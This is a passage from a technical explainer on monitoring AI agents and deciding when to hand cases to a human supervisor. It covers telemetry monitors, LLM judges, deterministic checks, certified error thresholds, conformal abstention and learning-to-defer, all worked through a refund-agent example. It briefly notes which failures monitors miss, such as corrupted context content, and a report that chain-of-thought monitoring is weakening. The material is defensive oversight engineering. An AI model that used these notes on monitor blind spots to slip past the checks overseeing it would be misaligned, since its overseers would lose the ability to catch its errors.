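The sum crosses the threshold at step 6, although no step comes near 3. If *z* follows a normal distribution, about one healthy step in 18 exceeds 1.6, so step 4 alone is weak evidence of failure. The chance that five independent healthy steps in a row all exceed 1 is about 1 in 10,000. The sum reacts slowly to sudden failures, because a single step at *z* = 3 adds only 2.5 to it. It therefore makes sense to keep the single-step rule as well. Dubey runs a separate sum for each type of telemetry, in a monitor fitted only to healthy runs, because averaging the types would dilute a shift in one of them.

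A team with thousands of past runs marked as successes or failures can train a monitor instead. The monitor in *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) converts each step into a record with fixed fields, including the action, tool, arguments, result and status. It turns the record's words into weighted counts, which a small recurrent network uses to update the estimated risk of failure after every step. Training requires only a label for each run's final outcome, and the monitor makes no language-model calls while it runs.

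Huang and colleagues tested it on four benchmarks with runs from 39 models. They trained on 70% of the runs and used 10% each for setting the threshold, choosing the version of the network and testing. They aimed for false alarms on 10% of successful runs. One variant forecast failure within three steps, and another forecast failure at any later point. In the table, lead is the share of a failed run remaining when the alarm went off, averaged over all failed runs, with missed failures counted as zero.

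| Benchmark | Caught, 3 steps | False alarms, 3 steps | Lead, 3 steps | Caught, any time | False alarms, any time | Lead, any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 51.4% | 7.4% | 3.5% | 65.7% | 9.1% | 40.1% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 99.7% | 12.3% | 16.5% | 87.8% | 10.8% | 55.3% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 74.1% | 9.0% | 5.9% | 69.6% | 10.1% | 56.0% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 96.4% | 9.5% | 22.4% | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.3% |

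The customer-service row is the closest match to the refund agent. Runs there averaged 15.5 steps, so the three-step version caught nearly every failure with two or three steps left. The other version missed one failure in eight but raised the alarm with more than half the run remaining. A detection rate means little unless we also know how early the alarm comes. An older method for finding anomalies in logs caught every failed run on three of the benchmarks, but with only 4% to 8% of the run remaining.

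Fuller logs seem to help a great deal. A recurrent network that received only each tool's name and status scored 12 to 22 points lower on average precision, a measure of ranking suited to rare failures. But the training set included other runs of every task in the test set. SkillsBench and TerminalBench have only 89 tasks each, so the monitor may have partly learned which tasks are hard. Huang and colleagues did not test it on new tasks or new agents.

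### A second model as judge

A judge is a second language model that reads the task and the record so far and gives a verdict. It needs only text and can take into account what the agent is trying to do, but it requires a model call at every check. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to raise an alarm at the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have let the run succeed. They started with Qwen2.5-7B and used about 2,300 runs in mathematics, coding and general agent tasks such as web research. In one stage, they trained the judge on pairs of records that differed only by the decisive step, teaching it to let one continue and stop the other. In the next, they used reinforcement learning to reward it for identifying the exact step and the agent responsible.

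On held-out runs, the trained judge scored 66.4 out of 100 on a measure that combines finding decisive errors with identifying the exact step where they occurred. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model without this training, scored 46.6, and the original Qwen model scored 21.1. A detector based on the token probabilities of the same small model scored 14.1. The judge's lead over DeepSeek was smallest on general agent tasks, where it scored 48.7 and DeepSeek scored 41.8.

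The biggest difference was in false alarms. The trained judge interrupted 2.4% of the sound runs and DeepSeek interrupted 43.2%, although the two located the exact step in similar shares of the failed runs (59.5% and 54.0%). A judge that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it had an independent 5% chance of doing so at each step, it would interrupt 43% of sound eleven-step runs.

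The rate in a shop would probably be higher than 2.4%. The sound runs had passed a filter that removed any run with an invalid tool call, but real agents often make a bad call and recover. The trained judge also did best on Who&When, an outside collection of runs, finding the exact step 57.7% of the time against 38.1% for GPT-4.1. Who&When contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often the judge would interrupt good ones.

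Huang and colleagues also tried DeepSeek-V4-Pro as an untrained judge, on 200 points sampled from their runs. On SkillsBench its average precision was 0.08, compared with about 0.09 for guessing and 0.59 for their own monitor. On TerminalBench it was 0.11, compared with about 0.07 for guessing and 0.56 for the monitor. The judge did clearly better than guessing on the customer-service tasks, at 0.40 against 0.09. The test was hard for the judge because it had to forecast failure within three steps without having seen how long such runs usually last.

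Judges and telemetry also miss different failures. In Dubey's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, caught 55% of failures and raised false alarms on 5% of healthy cases. It caught every agent that had drifted from its goal but only 18% of the cases in which corrupted content had entered the agent's context. The telemetry monitor caught all the corrupted-content cases. A judge can also read the agent's written reasoning, but the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make such monitoring work are weakening.

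### Deterministic checks against tool results

Some failures leave a contradiction that ordinary code can find. If the agent promises a €400 refund but the order database returned a price of €340, the controller can compare the two numbers without estimating any probability. Dubey tested a check that recomputes the total in an agent's answer from the tool results the agent received. It caught 60% of failures, and 96% when combined with a check that the agent had made every required call. Neither check flagged any of 63 healthy runs, though with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 5%. On 120 later runs, the figures were 54% and 93%, with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs.

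One even simpler check tests whether the final step is empty or ends on a bare tool call. It caught all seven runs in which an agent had silently given up. Another tests whether each tool result has the form that the tool normally returns. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the cases in which Dubey had corrupted the agent's context. It can't catch a false value in the right form, such as a price of €430 instead of €340, unless the controller can compare the value with another source.

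Written rules can also find violations in runs that count as successes. Huang and colleagues applied five rules to 359 retail runs, including one that refunds must go to the original payment method or the customer's gift card. They found violations in 21 of the 265 successful runs, six of which broke the refund rule. A monitor trained on final outcomes would learn to treat those runs as acceptable. But the rules flagged only 19 of the 94 failed runs, so most failures involved something the rules didn't cover.

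A shop that has just launched its agent could therefore start with deterministic checks on amounts and required calls, then add counts of loops and tool errors, since neither method requires data on past failures. A judge could then read the conversation before each refund, because the code can't detect that the agent has misunderstood the customer. Once the shop has enough runs with known outcomes, it could train a monitor.

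| Signal | Access needed | Cost in use | Failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability and entropy | Token probabilities from the provider | Almost none | Confident mistakes; false tool results that the agent accepted |
| Disagreement between samples | Text, and a way to sample without acting | Several extra answers per check | Mistakes the model repeats every time |
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens, or one call for a separate review | Confident mistakes, especially after a search |
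| Probe on activations | Model weights and past cases with outcomes | Almost none, but each model needs a new probe | Kinds of failure absent from its training cases |
| Step telemetry | Log of steps, with healthy runs or known outcomes | Very low; no model call | Invented or wrong content in a run that otherwise looks normal |
| Second model as judge | Text of the task and the run so far | One model call per check | Corrupted content that looks plausible |
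| Deterministic checks | Structured tool results and written rules | Very low, plus the work of writing the rules | False values in the right form; anything no rule covers |

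## Setting the point at which the controller steps in

To turn a signal into a decision, the shop has to choose the value at which the controller steps in. It can calculate that value from the costs of mistakes and hand-offs, or it can set an acceptable error rate and look for a threshold that meets it. The cost method needs a price for each outcome and a calibrated probability of success. The error-rate method instead needs past cases marked right or wrong.

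### A threshold from costs

Suppose the agent has a probability *p* of handling a case correctly, an error costs *L*, and a hand-off costs *g*, mostly in the supervisor's time. If the agent goes ahead, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*L*. If the supervisor never makes mistakes, a hand-off costs just *g*. The controller should therefore hand off when

*g* < (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *g*/*L*

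*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates Chow's rule with an example in which a rejection is a fifth as bad as an error, so the threshold is a 0.8 probability of being correct. Above that threshold, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The controller therefore needs accurate probabilities mainly around the threshold.

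Supervisors do make mistakes, though. If the receiver is right with probability *q*, a hand-off costs *g* plus the expected cost of the receiver's error, (1 − *q*)*L*. The controller should then hand off when

*g* + (1 − *q*)*L* < (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as *p* < *q* − *g*/*L*

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that the best possible rule is to hand over when the receiver's chance of success exceeds the first model's by more than the penalty for handing over, measured in errors. If the receiver is certain to succeed (*q* = 1), this becomes Chow's rule.

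With *L* = €100, *g* = €5 and *q* = 0.95, the threshold is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. At *p* = 0.80, the expected cost is €20 for going ahead and €10 for a hand-off. At *p* = 0.95, going ahead drops to €5 and a hand-off stays at €10. The table changes one number at a time.

| Case | *L* | *g* | *q* | Hand off below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | €100 | €5 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Errors cost more | €1,000 | €5 | 0.95 | 0.945 |
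| Errors cost less | €20 | €5 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Cheaper hand-off | €100 | €1 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Dearer hand-off | €100 | €20 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Perfect receiver | €100 | €5 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Weaker receiver | €100 | €5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The threshold never rises above *q*, however expensive an error is. A shop that ignored the supervisor's mistakes would also use a threshold of 0.95 in the last row. It would then hand over a case with *p* = 0.90 at an expected cost of €25, rather than go ahead at an expected cost of €10.

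The costs can differ from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for this by stating Chow's rule with a separate rejection cost for each input. If a wrong refund costs the shop its full amount, the threshold is 0.78 for a €30 refund and 0.94 for a refund on the €400 coffee machine. Refunds below about €5.26 are never worth sending to a supervisor. *Removable Defects* (2026) argues that a system is badly built if nobody can adjust its escalation threshold when the stakes rise.

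By this rule, the coffee machine refund goes ahead at *p* = 0.95. A fixed €200 limit still protects the shop when the estimate of *p* is wrong. The formula also uses one value of *q* for every case. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a single threshold on the first model's confidence is optimal when the receiver is equally accurate on all cases, but can be a poor choice when the receiver is a specialist.

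The main difficulty is estimating the costs. The shop can look up what a supervisor's time costs, but it can only guess how much business it would lose by wrongly refusing a refund. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a harder example, which is putting a price on the decision to disengage a car's autopilot. The paper starts from a permitted error rate instead of costs.

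### A threshold from a permitted error rate

Coverage is the share of cases the agent handles itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. If *s* is the confidence score and *τ* the threshold, then

coverage = P(*s* ≥ *τ*)

selective risk = P(wrong and *s* ≥ *τ*) / P(*s* ≥ *τ*)

A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, with one point for each threshold. Suppose the shop has checked ten past refunds and sorted them by confidence. Each row of the table shows the result of setting the threshold at that row's score.

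| Score | Outcome | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.92 | wrong | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 0.90 | right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.86 | right | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 0.81 | right | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 0.74 | wrong | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.66 | right | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 0.52 | wrong | 100% | 3 | 30% |

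If the shop accepts an error rate of 15%, it can set the threshold at 0.95 or stricter, or at 0.81, but not at the scores in between. The curve goes up and down because each right answer the agent adds lowers the error rate and each wrong one raises it. A stricter threshold can therefore have a higher selective risk than a looser one, which makes a good threshold harder to find.

A threshold of 0.81 would let the agent handle seven cases out of ten. The observed error rate at that threshold is 14%, but this is based on only one error in seven cases. At 90% confidence, the true error rate could be as high as 45%.

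### Certifying the threshold

To certify a threshold, the shop needs an upper bound on its true error rate. If the agent made *k* errors in the *n* held-out cases above the threshold, the bound is the value of *b* that solves

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = *δ*, summing over *j* from 0 to *k*

C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases from *n*. If the true error rate were *b*, the chance of seeing *k* or fewer errors would be only *δ*, so the shop can say with confidence 1 − *δ* that the true rate is at most *b*, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. A spreadsheet can compute *b* as the 1 − *δ* quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) use this form in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*.

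Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure sorts the held-out cases by confidence and runs a binary search over the thresholds. If the bound at the current threshold is below the target, the search moves to a looser threshold, and otherwise to a stricter one. The bound can fail by chance at each step, so the procedure divides *δ* by the number of steps.

The test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with about 5,000 images for choosing the threshold and a confidence level of 99.9%. The classifier got about 6.5% of images wrong when it had to answer every time. With a target error rate of 1%, it answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.9% of those wrong.

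A binary search assumes that stricter thresholds are safer, so it may fail to find a valid threshold, as Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*. In the ten-refund example, with a 15% target and the raw error rates, the search tries 0.90 first, finds a 20% error rate, moves to stricter thresholds and ends at 0.95. The agent then handles three cases instead of seven.

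*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids this assumption by testing, for each threshold, the hypothesis that the error rate is above the target. The shop may use a threshold only if the test rejects that hypothesis. The steps below follow the version that *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies to language models that choose among listed options.

1. Choose the permitted error rate *α* and the permitted chance of failure *δ*.
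2. Split the labelled cases at random into two halves.
3. Use the first half to tune the signal and to draw up a list of thresholds, ordered from the strictest to the loosest.
4. Take the strictest threshold. In the second half, count the cases that pass it and the errors among them.
5. Compute the Clopper–Pearson bound at confidence 1 − *δ*. If it is below *α*, accept the threshold and test the next one.
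6. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold accepted. If the first one fails, hand over every case.

The shop can test several thresholds without further correction. It can end up with a threshold whose true error rate is above *α* only if it accepts the first such threshold on the list, and the chance of that is at most *δ*, however many thresholds follow.

Suppose the second half contains 400 refunds, *α* is 5% and *δ* is 10%.

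| Threshold | Cases above it | Errors | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 60 | 0 | 0% | 3.8% | accept |
| 0.95 | 120 | 2 | 1.7% | 4.4% | accept |
| 0.90 | 200 | 5 | 2.5% | 4.6% | accept |
| 0.85 | 260 | 10 | 3.8% | 5.9% | stop |
| 0.80 | 320 | 15 | 4.7% | – | not tested |

The shop uses 0.90, and the agent handles half the cases. A shop that relied on observed rates would choose 0.80 and let the agent handle 80% of cases, without good evidence that the true error rate is below 5%.

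Thresholds chosen from observed rates often fail in practice. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) tested models that return a probability for each option on a list, such as the departments that could handle a customer's message. They ran 190 evaluations with calibration and test cases from the same source, and redrew the calibration cases thousands of times in each. Thresholds chosen from observed rates failed to keep the promised accuracy in 147 evaluations, while Learn then Test kept it in all 190. A less cautious rule with a Bayesian bound let the model decide more cases on average in 128 evaluations, but it doesn't guarantee the promised accuracy.

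### How many cases a certificate needs

With no errors, the equation for the bound reduces to (1 − *b*)ⁿ = *δ*. To certify an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, the shop needs 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which takes 299 cases. To certify at most 5% with 90% confidence, it needs 0.95ⁿ to be at most 0.10, which takes 45 cases. Each error raises the number of cases needed.

| Errors found | Cases for 1% at 95% confidence | Cases for 5% at 90% confidence |
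|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 45 |
| 1 | 473 | 77 |
| 2 | 628 | 105 |

These numbers count only the cases above the threshold. If 60% of refunds pass it, the shop needs about 500 labelled refunds to get 299 that pass, and more for the half of the data it uses to tune the signal. Someone has to check each of these refunds. Enough cases also have to pass the first threshold on the list, which is the strictest. If *α* is 5%, *δ* is 10% and only 30 refunds pass it, the test fails even with no errors, and the procedure stops before it reaches a usable threshold.

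More data can't certify every target. When the agent's error rate on all cases, *μ*, is above the target, the controller must hand over at least

(*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*)

of them, as Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, explains. A perfect signal would reach this minimum by handing over only wrong cases. A refund agent that is wrong 10% of the time must hand over at least 9.1% of cases to meet a 1% target. Kotte's own example is a 72-billion-parameter model that extracts names from text with an error rate of 24%. To get down to 10%, it must abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs.

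Real signals need many more hand-offs than the minimum. For Geifman and El-Yaniv's image classifier with a 1% target, the minimum is about 5.5%, but the classifier abstained on 21.4% of the test images. A signal that ranked the images better would reduce the difference. Kotte also tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target. At strict targets, even the most powerful of three bounds certified only 80.

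A controller can meet any error target by handing off nearly every case. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, therefore certify both a maximum error rate and a minimum share of cases that the system handles itself. If the data can't support both, their procedure issues no certificate. A shop that automates refunds to save its supervisor's time should set both numbers before it looks at the data, because a safe agent that handles only 3% of refunds saves almost no time.

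### Prediction sets and conformal abstention

Conformal prediction methods turn a model's scores into guarantees without assumptions about how the model works. They often give a set of possible answers instead of one, and "coverage" has a different meaning here. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines miscoverage as the probability that the set leaves out the true answer, so coverage is the probability that the set includes it. For a refund request, the set might contain "full refund" and "replacement part", and a 90% guarantee means that, on average, at least 90% of these sets contain the right decision.

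The coverage guarantee applies to all the sets together. If the controller lets the agent act whenever the set contains only one answer, the agent can be wrong more often than the overall miss rate. Suppose 100 requests produce 40 sets with one answer and 60 with several, and ten sets leave out the right decision. Coverage is the guaranteed 90%, but if all ten misses are among the single-answer sets, the agent is wrong in 10 of the 40 cases it handles, a selective risk of 25%. Saeed and colleagues used this single-answer rule as a baseline and note that it guarantees the coverage of the sets, not the selective risk.

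Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applied conformal methods to the decision whether a language model should answer at all. For each question, Gemini Pro gave one main answer and ten further samples. The model then judged how many of the samples agreed with the main answer, and the system abstained when that number was below a threshold. They chose the loosest threshold for which

(wrong answers given + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

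on *n* calibration questions. With 999 questions and *α* at 5%, the system may give at most 49 wrong answers. The extra 1 allows for the new question, whose outcome is still unknown. A simpler rule without it could exceed the limit when the calibration set was small. The method kept wrong answers within the limit on two sets of questions. On the set with longer answers, it abstained less often than a system that used token probabilities, and on short answers the two were similar.

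This formula doesn't count an abstention as an error, so the guarantee covers wrong answers as a share of all questions. If the system answers only 400 of the 999 questions and gets 49 wrong, its selective risk is 12%, although the certified limit is 5%. The shop has to decide whether it needs the share of all requests that end in a wrong refund, which determines its total losses, or the selective risk, which shows how far it can trust a refund that the agent has handled.

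The proof also doesn't carry over to selective risk. A stricter threshold can only reduce the number of wrong answers given, but it can raise the error rate among those answers. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) rewrites the target as

E[*Z*] − *α* E[*S*] ≤ 0

where *S* is 1 when the system answers and *Z* is 1 when it answers wrongly. Accepting another right answer lowers the left-hand side and accepting another wrong one raises it, so the standard theorem still doesn't apply directly.

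Linear Expectation Constraints (LEC) used the same inequality and chose the loosest threshold that satisfied it, with a small margin, on the calibration data. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) gives an exact counterexample in which the error rate at this threshold exceeds the target. The paper's repair starts from a threshold that separate data have shown to be safe and limits how many more calibration cases a looser threshold can let in. Suppose that at the safe threshold the agent handles half of all cases and gets 2% of those wrong, and the target is 5%. With 999 calibration cases, the more permissive version of the formula lets in at most 14 more, which raises coverage by about 1.4 percentage points. Learn then Test doesn't need this repair, because it tests the error rate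 at each threshold directly.

Other successors change the setting. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) drops the fixed calibration set and uses partial feedback to choose the abstention rule again each round. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) replaces uncertain claims in a long text with vaguer ones that the model is more confident about. For example, a refund agent that isn't sure the money will arrive on Tuesday could write "within a few days". Across five models, this gave a better trade-off between errors and retained information than removing the uncertain claims. The method may suit the agent's messages to customers, but it doesn't apply to payments, which can't be made vaguer.

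### What the guarantee doesn't cover

A certificate of 5% selective risk limits the average error rate across cases above the threshold. Those include easy and hard cases, so a particular refund may have more or less than a 95% chance of being right. The confidence level describes the calibration procedure. With *δ* at 10%, up to one in ten shops that follow the procedure correctly could end up with a threshold whose true error rate is above the target.

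The average can also hide a group with many errors. If 90% of the refunds the agent handles are ordinary returns with 1% errors and 10% are warranty claims with 11% errors, the overall rate is 2%. Salem and colleagues tested a single threshold on multiple-choice questions. After a mild change in the mix of groups, errors exceeded the budget in up to 47% of trials. Setting separate thresholds for groups and subgroups removed the violations on one benchmark for two of the three models, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

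Separate thresholds also need more data. If the shop wants 90% confidence that five groups all meet a 5% target, it can allow each group only a 2% chance of missing it. That takes 77 error-free cases per group, or 385 in total, compared with 45 for a single threshold. It would make sense to reserve separate thresholds for the few groups where errors are most expensive.

All these guarantees assume that the calibration cases and the cases in use are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from the same unchanging source meet this condition. Refunds from last year may not, if the shop has since changed its returns policy, updated the model or started selling furniture. The way the shop collects labels can also break the assumption, for example if it checks only the refunds that customers complained about, which don't represent the rest. When Brom and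 Weigang moved to newly collected items, certified thresholds failed to meet their guarantees in two of six cases, and larger changes can do more damage.

A certificate also depends on what the shop counts as an error. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested systems that turn questions into database queries. The usual check runs the generated query and a reference query on one example database and marks the answer right if the results match. But a wrong query can return the right result by coincidence. The permitted risk was 10% under these labels, but two SQL experts who judged the answers without seeing the labels put the actual risk at 20.0% for one model and 17.2% for another. A stricter automatic check also failed to match the experts' judgments, partly because some of the reference queries were wrong. If the shop marks a refund as right whenever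 nobody complains, it will count almost every undeserved refund as a success, and its certificate will reflect little of the money it is losing.

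## Training a policy that knows who will take over

A certified threshold limits the agent's errors, but it doesn't account for how well the supervisor handles the cases the agent hands off. Suppose half of the shop's difficult requests are damage claims, on which the agent is right 70% of the time and the supervisor 60%. The other half are warranty claims, on which the agent is right 90% of the time and the supervisor 98%. The agent is perfectly calibrated, so it reports 70% confidence on every damage claim and 90% on every warranty claim.

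| Rule | Damage claims | Warranty claims | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides everything | Agent, 70% | Agent, 90% | 80% |
| Supervisor decides everything | Supervisor, 60% | Supervisor, 98% | 79% |
| Hand over below 80% confidence | Supervisor, 60% | Agent, 90% | 75% |
| Whoever is more often right decides | Agent, 70% | Supervisor, 98% | 84% |

The 80% threshold does worse than leaving every case to the agent or every case to the supervisor. Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the agent handles every case if the threshold is below 70%, and the supervisor handles every case if it is above 90%. To reach 84%, the controller needs an estimate of the supervisor's accuracy on each kind of case.

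### The objective and the optimal rule

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced learning to defer. They train the system to minimise the average over all cases of

(1 − *s*) × (model's loss) + *s* × (receiver's loss)

where *s* is 1 if the system hands the case over and 0 if it doesn't. Selective prediction with a fixed penalty has the same objective, except that a constant replaces the receiver's loss. Madras and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent when the receiver's loss is the same on every case, as it would be for a supervisor who never makes mistakes.

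One test of the idea used court records to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. The receiver was a second model with extra information, but its predictions for younger defendants were flipped 30% of the time, which made it less accurate overall than the first model. The trained rule sent it more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones, and the best combinations were more accurate than either model alone. A supervisor who is worse than the agent on average can therefore still improve the results.

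Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the optimal rule for minimising errors. The system should hand over when

max P(*Y* = *y* | *x*) ≤ P(*M* = *Y* | *x*)

The left-hand side is the probability that the most likely answer to case *x* is right, and the right-hand side is the probability that the receiver's answer *M* is right. If hand-offs cost money, the rule becomes the earlier *p* < *q* − *g*/*L*, but now *p* and *q* both depend on the case. Suppose the right decision on a broken coffee machine is a full refund with probability 0.6, a replacement part with probability 0.3 and a refusal with probability 0.1. The controller hands this case over if the supervisor is right on 70% of such cases, but should let the agent decide if the supervisor is right on only 50%.

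### A loss that a network can learn from

Training a network means adjusting its weights in the direction that reduces a loss. The number of wrong decisions is a poor loss because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no decision, so it doesn't show which way to adjust them. Searching for the best rule directly is also computationally hard. Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function used in place of the error count.

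Mozannar and Sontag give the classifier one extra output, for handing over. The network assigns a probability *π* to each answer and to the hand-over option (⊥), and these probabilities add up to 1. The loss on one training case is

*L* = −log *π_y* − 1[*m* = *y*] log *π*_⊥

The first term, the ordinary classification loss, falls as the network puts more probability on the right answer, *y*. The second applies only when the receiver's answer, *m*, was right, and it falls as the network puts more probability on handing over. When both terms apply, they compete, because the answers and the hand-over option share the same total probability.

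For the coffee machine and a supervisor who is right 70% of the time, the loss is lowest when the network's outputs equal the four probabilities divided by 1 + 0.7. The outputs are then 0.35 for a full refund, 0.18 for a partial refund, 0.06 for a refusal and 0.41 for handing over. Handing over has the largest output, which matches the optimal rule.

A surrogate is consistent if minimising it also minimises the true error, given unlimited data and a model that can represent any rule. Mozannar and Sontag show that the loss from *Predict Responsibly*, extended to many classes, is not consistent. When they tried that loss on CIFAR-10 photographs, the system learned never to hand over. The classifier's loss on its training images fell towards zero while the simulated expert's stayed constant, so handing over always looked worse. This is also a reason to fit a hand-over rule on cases that the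 agent's model didn't see in training.

Real models can't represent every rule, so consistency guarantees less in practice than it seems to. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), the 2020 loss and several of its successors don't reliably find an error-free combination of classifier and rule even when the chosen type of model can represent one.

### Training together or keeping the model fixed

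Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the rule together, so the classifier can concentrate on the cases the receiver doesn't handle well. They compared this with training two models separately, one to answer and one to predict whether the expert would be right, and letting the more confident side decide. In 200 simulations with simple linear models, joint training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate. On CIFAR-10 with a much larger network, the average advantage was about 1 point, though with only 2,000 training images the joint system reached 70.1% and the separate one 62.3%. On a set of offensive tweets, the two were about equal. Joint training seems to help most when the model is small or the data are scarce.

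A shop whose agent runs on a commercial language model can't retrain that model, and usually wouldn't want to turn a general agent into a refund classifier. An external controller therefore usually needs the two-stage approach, which keeps the model fixed and learns only the rule. The shop could build one as follows:

1. Collect past cases with the agent's decision and signals, the correct decision, and a decision the supervisor made without seeing the agent's.
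2. Fit one small model that predicts from the signals and the type of case whether the agent is right.
3. Fit another that predicts whether the supervisor is right.
4. Hand over when the first probability is lower than the second minus *g*/*L*.
5. On new cases, compare the combined system with the agent alone and the supervisor alone.

The supervisor has to judge the cases in step 1 without seeing the agent's proposals, because a reviewer who sees a proposal may approve it out of habit. The supervisor's record would then be a copy of the agent's.

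The rule can be much smaller than the model it controls. *Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs* (Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues, 2024) puts a router with 4.39 million parameters in front of Llama-3.2-1B, a language model nearly 300 times as large, and two specialised models for finding answers in a text. All three answering models stayed fixed while the router learned from a penalty for each option, which was higher if the answer was wrong or came from a specialist. The whole system was about as accurate as Llama-3-8B and had at least four times as much accuracy per unit of computation. The specialists were much better than the small language model at this task, so there was a lot to gain from good routing. The paper also proves a bound on the system's excess error, which includes a term for the fixed model's shortcomings that a better rule can't reduce.

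A combined system can also treat a group of customers worse than either party would alone. In the tweet experiment, the classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English 23 percentage points more often than other harmless tweets. For a simulated expert, the gap was 3 points. When the more confident of the two decided, the gap grew to 45 points, and joint training did not reduce it significantly. The shop should compare rates of wrong refusals across customer groups for the agent and the supervisor together.

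### Choosing among several receivers

With several possible receivers, which this literature calls experts, the optimal rule picks whoever has the highest probability of being right, after subtracting a penalty for asking. The obvious way to extend the 2020 loss is to give each expert an output and add a term for every expert who was right. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that this gives cases unequal weight in training. If ten experts all decide a case correctly, that case gets eleven times as much weight as one they all get wrong. Adding an expert who duplicates another changes the weights again, even though the best decision stays the same.

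They compared this loss with four successors and a new loss of their own. In the test below, the systems classified CIFAR-10 photographs with the help of 8 or 32 simulated experts whose knowledge largely overlapped. Without experts, the classifier was right on about 91% of the images.

| Loss | How it treats the experts | Weakness | Accuracy, 8 experts | Accuracy, 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
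| Additive cross-entropy | Adds a term for each expert who was right | Gives too much weight to cases that many experts get right | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| One-versus-all | Makes a separate yes-or-no estimate for every answer and every expert | Probabilities of the answers need not add up to 1 | 90.1% | 88.0% |
| Asymmetric softmax | Estimates the experts' accuracy on its own scale | Errors in those estimates disturb the classifier | 86.0% | 78.3% |
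| Acceptable-set loss (2025) | Rewards the total probability on all right options | Doesn't rank the experts who were right | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| PiCCE (2026) | Rewards only the highest-scoring expert who was right | Lowers the scores of other experts who were also right | 85.8% | 85.9% |
| Decoupled loss (2026) | Makes one independent estimate per expert, beside an ordinary classifier | – | 91.8% | 91.9% |

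PiCCE's weakness affects rare specialists most. If a generalist has a slightly higher score than the one supervisor who understands espresso machines, each espresso case that both get right raises the generalist's score and lowers the specialist's. In a simulation of this problem, the decoupled loss chose the specialist on such cases with probability 0.994, while PiCCE did so with probability 0.

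The decoupled loss is

*L* = −log *p_y* − (*λ*/*J*) Σ [*t_j* log *u_j* + (1 − *t_j*) log(1 − *u_j*)]

where *p_y* is the classifier's probability for the right answer, *u_j* is the estimated probability that expert *j* is right, and *t_j* is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. *J* is the number of experts, and *λ* sets how much their part of the loss counts. The estimates don't share a total probability, so raising one doesn't lower another.

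The choice of loss mattered less with real people. On photographs that human annotators had labelled, the decoupled system was right 96.2% of the time, whether it had 5, 10 or 20 annotators. Systems trained with the other losses were right between 94.6% and 96.0% of the time, and the classifier alone about 89%. The annotators were different from image to image, so this test couldn't show whether a system learns the strengths of a particular person.

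The decoupled loss also suits an external controller because a team can fit the estimates for its supervisors without changing the agent. In tests on images of clothing, Montreuil and colleagues lost very little accuracy by keeping the model fixed. Training the classifier and the expert estimates in two stages changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points compared with training separate networks at the same time. A single shared network was about 0.4 points more accurate than separate ones.

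### Limited time and missing labels

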